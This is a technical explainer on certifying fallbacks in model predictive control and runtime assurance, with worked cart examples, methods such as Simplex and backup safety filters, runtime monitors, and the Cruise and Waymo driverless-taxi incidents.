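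The original plan would have worked. Applying its stored second input, u = 0, without replanning would have brought the system within 0.002 of the target. A three-step horizon also solves the problem, because the controller can then apply u = 0 first to remove the large b and deal with the tiny a afterwards.

Recursive feasibility therefore does not guarantee that a system reaches its safe state if the model is even slightly wrong. An approver should ask whether the system finishes a fallback once it starts one or chooses again at every step.

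Linear systems with convex constraints do not have this problem, as Grimm, Messina and colleagues point out. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The corridor cart is such a system, but a pillar in the corridor would make its set of permitted positions non-convex. Teel adds in a talk abstract, *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, that engineers can recast some problems with state constraints to guarantee robust stability.

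The failures also require the optimal cost to jump somewhere inside the region where plans exist. In the example, if the planner minimises the sum of squared distances, the cost is 25 from (0, 5) and about 50 from (0.001, 5). Such a jump suggests fragility but doesn't prove it. *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) analyses a system in which an input u changes one variable by u and another by u³. Its optimal cost jumps along a curve, yet MPC with a three-step horizon is robust. Without a disturbance, the first move always takes the system to a region away from the curve, and the gap between that region and the curve widens with distance from the target. A small disturbance can therefore push the system across the curve only near the target, where the jump is small.

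### A reserve outside the plan

A designer can prepare for a broken assumption by holding some capacity back. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (Quan, Jeddi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The ordinary certificate assumes that new information about the pedestrian never makes the position limit stricter than previously forecast, which in effect sets the error bound in that direction to zero. The safe state is a complete stop, and avoiding a collision is a hard constraint.

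If the forecast is too optimistic, the controller relaxes less important limits in a fixed order. It first permits more jerk, meaning faster changes in acceleration, and permits harder braking only if that is not enough. For each option, one neural network estimates how far the limit must be relaxed, and another predicts whether an acceptable plan would then exist.

In Quan and colleagues' simulation, the pedestrian's position suddenly changes by 1 m after 2.5 seconds. Allowing more jerk would not be enough to restore an acceptable plan, so the controller also relaxes the braking limit. About a second later, relaxing the jerk limit is enough again, and the car stops without a collision. They also tried ordinary penalties for breaking each limit. With suitable weights, these gave a similar result, but tuning the weights could not guarantee the order of priority.

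If the braking cart keeps such a reserve by planning with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared when its brakes can deliver 3, it can stop from 1 metre per second in 0.17 m instead of the planned 0.25 m. The extra 8 cm is available only because the plan did not use the brakes' full capacity. If 2 were the physical limit, raising the limit in the software would produce a plan that the brakes could not carry out.

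The method replaces the first error bound with a larger one, and the proof holds only if each unexpected error stays below it. The larger bound depends on how far the designer lets the less important constraints move and on how accurate the networks are. If an error exceeds this bound, the published algorithm reports failure and exits, though a moving car would still need some way to respond.

### A late correction

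So far the model had the right form and only the size of the error was wrong. Now suppose every push is within 0.1 m, but each correction reaches the wheels one step late. The error then follows

e(k+1) = e(k) − 0.5e(k−1) + w(k)

Three pushes of 0.1 m in the same direction raise the error from 0 to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.25 m. A cart meant to hold at 0.8 m is then at 1.05 m, although no push exceeded the certificate's limit. Pushes that alternate with the worst possible timing can raise the error around a fixed plan to 0.33 m.

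The designer could measure thousands of pushes, find that none exceeds 0.1 m, and still have an invalid certificate. A designer who knew about the delay could count the missing part of each correction as an extra push. The bound would then have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.23 m, and the tube would have to widen from 0.2 to about 0.47 m. That tube is wider than the true worst case of 0.33 m because the enlarged bound ignores how successive errors are related.

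The correction −e, which gave the narrowest tube, performs worse with the delay. Its errors no longer die away, and badly timed pushes of 0.1 m can add 0.4 m to the error every six steps. A designer who compared the two corrections only by tube width would choose −e, which fails completely with the delay.

### One model behind the plan and the fallback

The fallback gives less protection than an approver may expect if the same model error can defeat both it and the plan. Suppose the plan and the fallback each fail in 1 per cent of runs. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run in 10,000. If half of the plan's failures come from a model error that also defeats the fallback, both fail in about 0.5 per cent of runs, some 50 times as often.

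The braking cart can fail in this way. It plans to brake at 2 m/s², starting 0.28 m from the limit, and stop 3 cm short of it. Its fallback is an emergency stop that uses the same brakes and assumes the same deceleration. On a wet floor that allows only 1.5 m/s², the cart needs 0.33 m to stop, so the plan and the emergency stop both overshoot the limit by 5 cm. Checking the fallback with the same model would repeat the error.

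In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to describe the states from which a robot arm can come to rest within 45 steps. They use these states, with a safety margin, as the safe set. When they tested 100,000 states near the edge of each of two learned sets, the solver found no way to satisfy the invariance condition for 0.91 per cent of the tested states in one set and 0.72 per cent in the other. Neither set therefore supports the usual shift argument.

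They respond by requiring less of the set. Some of their controllers let the arm leave it for a limited number of steps, provided it can return. One of these, the receding-constraint controller, records which future step of the last plan was inside the set and brings that requirement one step closer at each cycle, until a new plan ends in the set. Another, the parallel-constraint controller, looks for a plan that enters the set at each possible step of the horizon and uses the one that enters latest. Under the loosest condition they tested, the failure rates fell to 0.02 and 0.071 per cent. A certificate can also fail because of a mathematical error, even if the model is right. They correct one in their earlier proof for the receding-constraint controller, which had assumed that the state meeting the requirement stayed the same from one cycle to the next.

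If these controllers can't find an acceptable new plan, they follow the last one to a state in the safe set, and from there a separately computed path brings the arm to rest. Lunardi and colleagues prove that this abort procedure never breaks a constraint, provided that the arm can stop from every state in the set and that the computer finds the stopping path in time. However, the stopping path is computed from the same equations for the arm as the main plan. If the arm is heavier than the model assumes, the motors may be too weak to follow either path.

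Lunardi and colleagues tested the controllers with wrong models by randomly changing the masses and other inertial properties of the arm's links. At each error level, they ran 100 simulations of the arm reaching through a window-shaped obstacle. Because none of the methods accounts for model error directly, they added small margins by hand: 0.4 per cent of each joint's range and 1.5 mm around obstacles. The controllers generally failed more often as the model error grew. In a second test, with errors of up to 10 per cent and varying margins, the receding-constraint and parallel-constraint controllers had about 10 per cent fewer failures at small margins than controllers with no terminal constraint or an ordinary one. Larger margins reduced failures further. The researchers chose the error levels by hand to illustrate the trend, so the results do not establish a safe margin for a real arm.

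The safest controller in the simulations required every plan to end with the arm at rest, so it did not need a learned set. In an earlier test without model errors, it never failed in 400 runs, whereas the controller with no terminal condition failed in almost 70 per cent of runs at the shortest horizon. But requiring plans to end at rest made the arm move more slowly. With a horizon of 45 steps, this controller's tracking cost was more than 30 per cent above the optimum, compared with 15 to 18 per cent for the controllers that used the learned set.

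Lunardi and colleagues also ran the receding-constraint controller on a real arm and recorded no constraint violations. Because the joints had high friction, they planned each step from the previous prediction instead of the arm's measured position. A difference between the model and the arm therefore could not leave the planner without a plan, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the fallback works when there is such a difference.

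### Searching for the model's mistakes

Model errors do more harm when an optimiser chooses among plans. Suppose a planner compares 20 plans and predicts how much room each would leave for the fallback. Every plan actually leaves 5 cm too little, but the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Any single plan then has a 16 per cent chance of appearing to have a working fallback, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 97 per cent. The planner submits a plan that appears to have a working fallback for approval and discards the rest.

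Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, and it grows with the number of plans. If all the plans really have equal room, the best-looking of 20 appears to have about 9 cm more room than it has, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 16 cm more. A more powerful planner can therefore produce a worse fallback from the same model, even without any intent to mislead.

Testing the model on typical plans does not reveal the problem, because the planner does not choose a typical plan. Suppose a map of the corridor floor is correct except at one spot near the wall, where it shows the floor sloping towards the middle when it actually slopes towards the wall. Randomly chosen routes would seldom pass that spot. A planner whose objective rewards driving close to the wall would choose a route through it, because the fallback looks easiest there.

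If the model never overstates the available room by more than 10 cm for any plan, and the planner requires at least 10 cm to spare, then every plan it accepts has a fallback, however many plans it searches. A bound that holds for only 95 per cent of plans doesn't guarantee this, because the planner may select one of the other 5 per cent.

### A safe state that is not safe

All the failures described so far concern whether the system reaches its safe state. Two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco show what can happen when the description of what counts as safe is wrong.

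On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove on to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. In its November 2023 recall report to the US road safety regulator, Cruise attributed the second movement to the collision-detection software, which had classified the impact as one from the side. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after some collisions instead of leaving it where it stood. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track her.

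Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, since a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The path was short and slow, and the car could have stood at the kerb indefinitely. But the car was already stationary, and moving it made things worse because there was a person underneath. The car's world model did not include that person, so a certificate based on the model could have passed the manoeuvre with generous margins for position and speed, and wider margins would not have helped.

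Misreading the collision also led the software to choose the wrong fallback. The vehicle could have stayed put, which would have been right, but the software chose the other option using the same wrong description that it would have used to check that choice. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a crash like this one. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below even the higher estimate of once every 10 million miles.

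In the second incident, on 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

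Stopping and asking for help is a reasonable fallback for one car at one broken traffic light, but it relies on a quick answer, which depends on how many other cars are asking. Suppose a team can answer ten requests a minute and twenty arrive. The queue grows by ten every minute, so a car that asks half an hour after the backlog begins waits another half an hour. Trials with isolated broken lights would not reveal this delay, because each car would get its answer promptly.

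Waiting may break none of a car's own constraints, but a street full of waiting cars can hold up buses and fire engines. Waymo suspended its service during the power cut and told its cars to pull over and park. It later announced that it would give them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. That change reduces the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks, so each car relies more on its own model of the junction.

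## Can checks during execution catch a wrong model while the fallback still works?

An approver reads a plan before the system carries it out, but many model errors show up only during execution. Designers therefore add runtime checks, which come in two kinds. One kind uses the model to predict whether a fallback will still exist after the next step. The other, a monitor, compares observations with predictions to find out whether the model still fits. A system with only the first kind can approve a step that eliminates the fallback, because the check is subject to every error in the model.

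### Keeping a trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simpler, verified baseline controller. A decision module relays the advanced controller's commands while the baseline controller could still take over safely, and switches to the baseline controller before a safe takeover becomes impossible. The module must check more than whether the next state is within limits, because the braking cart stayed within its limits long after it had lost its fallback.

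The module must also allow for the time between its checks. At 1 metre per second, the braking cart needs 0.25 m to stop. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared, the cart could travel 0.105 m between checks and reach 1.1 metres per second. It would then need just over 0.30 m to stop, so the module has to switch when about 0.41 m remains, not 0.25 m.

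Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, used a computer proof assistant to establish a general rule for such systems. The whole system stays safe, whatever the advanced controller does, if three conditions hold:

- at the start, the system is safe, and either the module's test passes or the baseline controller can take over;
- if the advanced controller runs for at most one checking interval after a passed test, the system stays safe, and at the end either the test passes again or the baseline controller can take over;
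- the baseline controller keeps the system safe from every state in which it can take over.

Slagel and colleagues applied the rule to a braking vehicle and found the necessary limit on the checking interval only while working through the proof.

The last condition is often the hardest to meet. According to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, engineers can compute a baseline controller and a switching rule for linear systems with linear limits, but have no direct method for nonlinear ones. Their black-box version of Simplex removes the need to verify the baseline controller in advance. At each step:

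1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller, which may itself be a neural network, extends that command into a sequence meant to end safely.
3. The decision module uses the model to check that the system would stay within its limits throughout the sequence, and forever afterwards if it kept repeating the last command.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old sequence. It then executes the first command of the stored sequence.

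The safety proof uses the shift argument again. The unexecuted part of a safe sequence is still safe, and the module replaces it only with another safe sequence. The system needs one safe sequence to start with. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that this should be much easier to supply than a controller that is safe from every state the advanced controller might reach.

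A check must finish quickly even though it covers all future time, so it relies on some property of the final state. For a group of robots, Sheikhi and colleagues extend a line from each robot's final position in its direction of travel and require that no two lines cross. They also tested 15 simulated F-16 aircraft that had to cross a circle. When neural networks flew the aircraft unchecked, two collided. With the decision module, the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart and formed a pattern like a roundabout.

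The black-box version still predicts with a model, which Mehmood and colleagues assume is accurate. They don't consider this assumption overly burdensome because traditional control theory also relies on it. The module stores commands instead of responses to measurements, so no sequence could pass the check for the corridor cart with pushes of up to 0.1 m. Some steady push within that bound would carry the cart to a wall, whichever last command it repeated. The method suits systems that can end in a state where disturbances no longer move them, such as a cart parked with its brakes on.

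### Simulating the fallback before every step

Other designs start from a fixed fallback controller, which responds to measurements, and a terminal safe set where that controller can keep the system. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these designs. Each supervises a task controller that pursues the goal with no safety guarantee. The table gives each design's decision rule and the share of time it let the task controller's commands through unchanged, averaged over five simulated trials per scenario.

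| Design | Decision rule | Unchanged, hallway | Unchanged, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | Simulate one step of the task controller, then the fallback. If the path stays within the limits and ends in the terminal safe set, take the step. Otherwise start the fallback now. | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | Simulate task-controller stretches of different lengths, each followed by the fallback. Continue if any of them passes. | 87.5% | 100% |
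| Backup barrier functions | Simulate the fallback from the present state and find how much room it would leave. Apply the command closest to the task controller's that does not use up this room too fast. | 28.8% | 60.8% |

The braking cart illustrates the barrier rule. Suppose the room left after an emergency stop may shrink each second by at most five times its present size. At 1 metre per second and 0.45 m from the limit, an emergency stop would leave 0.20 m, so the room may shrink by 1 metre per second. Coasting shrinks it at that rate, so the cart may coast. At 0.30 m from the limit, an emergency stop would leave only 0.05 m, so the cart must brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. The full method applies the same rule to every point on the stopping path, which can require harder braking.

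In the hallway scenario, an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passes through at 3 metres per second. The robot can move at only 1.5 metres per second, so it has to shelter in a side pocket. Shielding and barrier functions kept sending it back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once, then left for the goal as soon as the simulation found a later moment at which the fallback would work.

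Kim and colleagues say this reduces needless intervention, which is true if the model is right. But gatekeeper may accept a state from which no fallback can safely start immediately. For example, a cart halfway across a railway line must continue to the far side before it can stop safely. If its motor fails on the line, it can't carry out the certified plan of continuing and then stopping. Gatekeeper can also rely on a longer prediction than shielding. In the hallway, it simulated up to 10 seconds of the task controller and 12 seconds of the fallback, so it could depend on a forecast of the obstacle's movement 22 seconds ahead, whereas shielding needed 12.1 seconds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three designs depend on the accuracy of the model and the quality of the fallback controller.

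### When the present state is uncertain

These simulations start from the present state, which a real system can only estimate from its sensors. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) extend the barrier method to systems whose state estimate has a known maximum error. Their controller simulates the fallback from the estimated state, surrounds the simulated path with an envelope that contains the true path, and requires the whole envelope to stay within the limits. The envelope must account for error in both the starting state and the fallback's steering, which also relies on the estimate. They prove that the true state stays safe and that an acceptable command always exists, even with limited actuators.

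If the braking cart's speed estimate is 0.1 metres per second too low, the cart needs about 5 cm more than predicted to stop. If the position estimate can also be wrong by 2 cm, the cart must start braking when its estimated remaining distance is about 0.32 m instead of 0.25 m.

Van Wijk and colleagues deliberately left disturbances out of this method's equations of motion, because their related work had covered bounded disturbances with a perfectly known state. Disturbances and state uncertainty are hard to separate in practice, because the estimator uses the same equations to predict the next state before correcting the prediction with a measurement. An error in the equations can therefore also push the estimation error past its stated bound.

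### Detecting, switching and recovering in time

A monitor helps only if detection, switching and the fallback manoeuvre all finish before the system leaves the states from which the fallback truly works. But the designer can compute these states only with the model, and an alarm means that the model is wrong.

Suppose the corridor cart measures its offset exactly and its certificate assumes pushes of at most 0.1 m. A single push of 0.15 m refutes this bound, but the cart can detect the violation only after the push has moved it. Suppose the planned position was 0.8 m. If the cart was at the outer edge of its tube, the push takes it out of the corridor before the alarm is raised. If it was exactly at its planned position, the push moves it to 0.95 m, and it can still steer to safety before the next push.

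A designer can prepare for this by leaving room for the first push that exceeds the bound. While the bound holds, the ordinary correction brings the cart to within 0.1 m of its planned position before each push. If the plan stays within 0.75 m of the middle, a first excessive push of 0.15 m takes the cart no further than 1 m, and the fallback then steers inwards as hard as it can. Without a monitor, the tube would have to contain any number of such pushes, which would lower the planning limit from 0.75 m to 0.70 m. For pushes of up to 0.3 m, the limit is 0.6 m with the monitor and 0.4 m without it.

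Delay reduces this benefit. If the ordinary correction acts for one more step before the fallback takes over, the limit for pushes of 0.15 m falls from 0.75 to 0.725 m. A second step of delay lowers it to about 0.71 m, and a very slow monitor is no better than the wider tube. The monitor allows a smaller margin, but the certificate still needs the designer to state a bound on the first surprise.

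Even a monitor that detects the error inside the corridor may be too late. In the earlier cart example, corrections reach the wheels one step late, and three steady pushes of 0.1 m carry the cart from 0.8 to 1.05 m. After the second push the cart is at 1.0 m, but the model, which leaves out the delay, predicted 0.85 m without that push. The discrepancy of 0.15 m raises the alarm, and the controller orders a full correction. On the next step, however, the wheels carry out the 0.05 m correction ordered one step earlier, so the third push still takes the cart past the limit.

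Measurement error makes detection itself unreliable. Suppose each position reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 m in either direction. The monitor computes

r = y⁺ − y − u = w + n⁺ − n

where y and y⁺ are successive readings, u is the correction between them, w is the push, and n and n⁺ are the sensor errors. Under the assumed bounds, r can be as large as 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 m, so any discrepancy up to that size fits the model. A push of 0.15 m produces a value between −0.05 and 0.35 m and can easily pass unnoticed. If the sensor errors are independent and every value in their range is equally likely, the monitor detects such a push only about 3 per cent of the time.

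Adding the discrepancies over several steps helps, because all the sensor errors except the first and last cancel. Over k steps, a total of up to 0.1k + 0.2 is consistent with the model, while steady pushes of 0.15 m produce at least 0.15k − 0.2. The monitor is therefore certain to detect them by the ninth step. That may be too late for a cart holding at 0.8 m, which can leave the corridor after two steps. It is soon enough for a cart holding in the middle, which stays within 0.4 m of the middle even though its corrections now rely on inaccurate readings.

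The designer could also lower the alarm threshold from 0.3 m to 0.2 m. The monitor would then detect more of the oversized pushes, but it would also raise false alarms, each of which would interrupt the task and start a fallback that has its own risks.

### A drone above a fan

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built a monitor into the system that supervised a drone learning to fly. A Gaussian process, fitted to flight data, estimates the disturbance at each height and speed and gives a range intended to contain it with 95 per cent probability. The designers then use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to calculate the drone's best response to the worst disturbances within that range. This gives each state a value that measures how close the drone would come to the floor or ceiling with that response.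 The learning controller may do anything while the value is positive, and a safe controller takes over when the value reaches zero.

The states whose value is at least some chosen number form an invariant set, and these sets are nested like the areas inside contour lines on a map. Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe controller can hold the drone inside a contour if the disturbance range is correct everywhere along that contour, even if it is wrong elsewhere. The tube's proof holds only if the bound is correct throughout the region. The contour result depends on continuous movement, because a system that moves in jumps, like the corridor cart, could cross the contour without ever being on it.

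The strongest monitor they describe would calculate the probability that some contour between the drone and the edge of the safe set has a correct range along its whole length. Numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, too few for a useful estimate. The drone flew with a simpler monitor, which calculates the probability that the range is correct at the current state and switches to the safe controller if that probability falls below a threshold. This gives a weaker guarantee. It covers only whether the value falls at that state, not whether the drone stays safe for the rest of the flight.

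In one experiment, the drone narrowed its disturbance range too early, using only its first 10 seconds of data, and computed a safe set that was too large. The monitor caught the error when measured disturbances came close to the edge of the new range, and it repeatedly kept the drone away from the floor. A second recalculation, after 20 seconds of data, corrected the safe set. Any method that adapts its error bound during operation risks narrowing it too early.

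In another experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan about 45 seconds into the flight. The fan stood on the ground and pointed slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The assumed range for disturbances was 2 metres per second squared in either direction. Without the monitor, the drone hit the floor repeatedly. With it, the drone detected the discrepancy near the floor and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

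The monitor had time to act because the airflow grew stronger gradually as the drone came down. Fisac and colleagues derive how long a correct range is guaranteed to stay correct. They divide the distance between the present disturbance and the edge of the range by the fastest rate at which that distance can shrink. If the disturbance is 0.5 metres per second squared inside the range and the gap can shrink by at most 1 metre per second squared each second, the range will hold for at least half a second. The calculation needs a limit on how sharply the disturbance can vary from place to place. It also treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, so it doesn't cover a fan that comes on in mid-flight. If the fan came on when the drone was just above the floor, the first unusual measurement might come too late.

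### An alarm by the first fault

A drone that loses its camera may be unable to locate itself, and a fallback that depends on the camera fails too. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore lets the fallback use only measurements that don't depend on the learned vision system. It replaces the usual terminal safe set with a recovery set, in which the system can remain safe using only those measurements. For example, a drone that has landed is in such a set, unless it landed on a road.

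At each step, the controller plans an ordinary course and a fallback that share their first input. The fallback must reach the recovery set for every disturbance and every vision error within stated bounds. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the controller follows the fallback it has already computed. In one simulation, a drone must cross a road without landing on it. It keeps a landing place on the near side within reach, slows down, and crosses once it has found a fallback that ends on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after losing its vision crash-landed on the road.

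The proof requires the alarm to sound no later than the first moment at which the vision error exceeds its bound. Vision errors can be arbitrarily large after that moment, so a later alarm is outside the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm with conformal prediction. They collect test runs in which the true position is known, find the first fault in each, and record the score that an anomaly detector gave at that moment, so that each run counts as one sample. The probability of missing a fault is then at most

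δ + 1/(n + 1) + d

where δ is the designer's setting, n is the number of recorded faults, and d, between 0 and 1, measures how far conditions at the first fault differ between calibration and operation. With d = 0, a useful monitor that misses at most 5 per cent of faults needs at least 20 recorded faults. If d is 0.2, the same monitor may miss up to 25 per cent.

The experiment used a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, while the tests included night, rain and snow. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line, and the designers' bound on vision errors was 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading. The fallback was to brake to a stop. In 900 test runs, carried out after 100 calibration runs, the share of missed faults stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting, and there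 were almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5 per cent.

With the limit at 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of those that stopped would have left it if they had not stopped. The test conditions came from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so d was zero by design. An approver who relies on the result elsewhere has to judge whether the calibration runs included the kinds of weather the aircraft will meet, because no formula can determine this.

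### Staying where the model has data

Both methods wait for a discrepancy or a high anomaly score. A system could instead avoid situations in which its model is likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does this for a learned world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change with the robot's actions. A classifier trained on labelled examples marks some of the compressed states as failures. Using only the world model, the safety filter calculates which states still have a fallback that can avoid failure. If the task controller's next action would lead to a state without such a fallback, the filter replaces that action.

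In one simulation, a car must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training data contain no run in which the car enters the rectangle. When the model predicts such a run, the car in the prediction jumps out of the rectangle to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the real car drive in. Checking whether the predicted state looks unusual would not help, because the predicted state is an ordinary one.

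Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty about the transition from one state to the next by training several networks to make the same prediction and calculating how much they disagree. Suppose the robot is about to pull a block from a tower. If every network predicts the same wide range of movements, the outcome is random but familiar. If each predicts a narrow range and the ranges differ, the training data are not enough to determine the range of outcomes. The method counts only this disagreement, not the randomness. It treats any transition with disagreement above a threshold as a failure, so the fallback steers away from unfamiliar situations as it does from known hazards.

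Sinha and colleagues had recorded faults, so they could use conformal prediction to limit the probability of missing one. Seo and colleagues also use conformal prediction to set their threshold, but they cannot record hazards that nobody has encountered. They instead calibrate on ordinary data and limit how often the filter rejects a familiar transition. This gives no probability that the filter will recognise a new hazard. They tested the filter on three vision-based tasks, in simulation and on a real robot arm, and found that it prevented failures even though the training data covered only some of the possible hazards. In one task, a person steered the arm to play the block-stacking game Jenga. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) pursues a related aim by combining learned world models of this kind with robust MPC and conformal prediction.

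### Errors that leave no trace

A monitor can compare predictions with observations only in states the system has visited and for commands it has carried out. Suppose the corridor floor is level for 50 m and then slopes steeply towards one wall. The cart can drive the first 50 m with every prediction correct to the millimetre, and the monitor will still have no evidence about the slope. Similarly, Fisac and colleagues' drone had little evidence about the airflow while it flew at heights the airflow barely reached.

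Estimating uncertainty in places the system has not been requires an assumption, such as a Gaussian process's kernel. Seo and colleagues' filter measures uncertainty by how much its networks disagree, but the networks all learned from the same data. If that data leads them all to the same wrong prediction, the measured uncertainty will be low.

The fallback is a special case of a state not yet visited, because a system that is working normally doesn't use it. The braking cart on the wet floor, for example, can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 2. While it rolls at a steady speed, every prediction is correct. A check that simulates the emergency stop with the assumed brakes will pass each step until 0.25 m remains, although the cart needs 0.33 m to stop. The first braking command reveals the error, but by then the cart can no longer stop in time.

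Engineers can get this evidence earlier by trying the fallback where failure does no harm. If the cart brakes hard for a moment while it is still a metre from the limit, it can measure its real deceleration and start its emergency stop 0.33 m from the limit. The trial must be as demanding as the emergency. Braking gently at 1 m/s² works equally well on a wet and a dry floor, so it would not reveal the problem. The result applies only to the stretch of floor where the cart tried the fallback.

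Rehearsal is most useful when the fallback is always the same manoeuvre, as in classic Simplex, where engineers can test the baseline controller for months before anyone relies on it. The black-box version of Simplex stores a new sequence at almost every step, so the one used in an emergency will usually be one the system has never carried out.

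## Can a fallback be certified with no trusted model at all?

A rehearsal replaces a prediction with an observation, but an approver cannot use observations alone to certify a fallback that the system has never executed from its present state. Even an approver who distrusts every available model must assume something about the world to certify such a fallback.

### Two worlds with one record

A cart rolls at 1 metre per second towards the edge of a loading dock, 0.4 m away. Its fallback is an emergency stop, and it has never braked hard on this stretch of floor. The argument has four premises:

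1. The approver knows only a finite record of past states, commands and observations.
2. The system has never executed the fallback from its present state.
3. Any world that would have produced the same record may be the real one.
4. The approver decides by a rule whose only inputs are the record and the proposed fallback.

In a dry world, the cart brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops after 0.25 m. In an oily world, oil covers this stretch of floor, and a cart that brakes slides over the edge. The oil doesn't affect a cart rolling at a steady speed, so the record is the same in both worlds, and the rule gives the same answer. If it certifies the stop in the dry world, it also certifies it in the oily one. A rule that never certifies a failing fallback must therefore reject every fallback that the system has not yet executed from where it is.

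The argument does not make the oily world likely. It shows only that the record cannot exclude it.

Refusing a certificate doesn't make the cart safe, because the cart is already moving. Even a parked cart can't be certified safe from a finite record alone, because a safe state has to last indefinitely and the record can't rule out the dock giving way later.

The closest published version is the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell which is which. No learning method can guarantee high reward here without further assumptions. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into three groups: the agent can recover from every error, has enough knowledge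 in advance, or can ask for help.

An approver can't use the first of these, because it assumes what the certificate is supposed to establish. Plaut and colleagues point out that the assumption can also be built into the measure of success. Some guarantees compare the agent only with the best anyone could still do from its current position. An agent that has entered Hell then counts as successful, since all its remaining actions are equally bad.

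### Which premises can give way?

Even if the cart has already braked hard from this position and speed and stopped in time, the approver can infer that it will stop again only by assuming that the recorded state includes everything that matters, that the world still responds in the same way, and that chance plays no part. Without these assumptions, the same record also fits a world in which the cart fails to stop, such as one where the brakes overheat on the eleventh stop after ten good ones. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the same point about learning from a human. If the environment changes over time, seeing someone take an action safely in a given state does not show that it is still safe. If chance plays a part, repeated trials can support only a statistical limit like those discussed earlier.

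Restricting the possible worlds is more powerful. If the approver assumes that the cart can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more anywhere on the dock, it needs at most 0.33 m to stop, and the certificate holds at 0.4 m. The assumption works because it excludes the oily world. It is also a crude world model, since it partly predicts what happens when the cart brakes.

Letting the rule certify at random helps little. Suppose the approver requires that it certify a failing fallback at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the world is like. The rule certifies equally often in the dry and the oily world, so it can certify the working fallback at most 5 per cent of the time too.

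The approver could instead start with a belief about how likely each world is. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two worlds only if it is more likely in one than in the other. If the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the dry world before the cart starts rolling, they are still 99 to 1 after a million uneventful metres. The record can eliminate other worlds, but the odds between these two come entirely from the initial belief.

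The argument does not apply to the methods below because each adds knowledge that the record does not contain. They differ in what they add and how much of the model they replace.

### Repeating what has worked

The most direct use of a record is to return to states from which the system has already reached safety. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) applies this idea to repeated tasks, such as laps of a racetrack, where every run has the same starting state, constraints and objective. When a run reaches the target, the controller stores all the states from that run, and each new plan must end in one of the stored states.

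Suppose the corridor cart starts 0.8 m from the middle and, on its first run, applies a cautious correction of −0.2 four times, passing through 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 before reaching 0. On the second run, a planner that looks one step ahead can aim for 0.4, because the first run recorded a way to reach 0 from there. If the planner finds nothing better, it can apply the two stored corrections. From 0.4 it can reach 0 in one step, so the second run takes two steps instead of four.

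The proof uses the shift argument, but the appended input is the one an earlier run applied at the plan's final state. Rosolia and Borrelli's theorem assumes one successful first run that kept within all the limits. For a racing car, they suggest following a path at very low speed. The theorem then guarantees that the controller finds an acceptable plan at every step of every later run, and that the target is asymptotically stable, meaning that the system settles there and stays close if it starts close. They also prove that the cost never rises from one run to the next.

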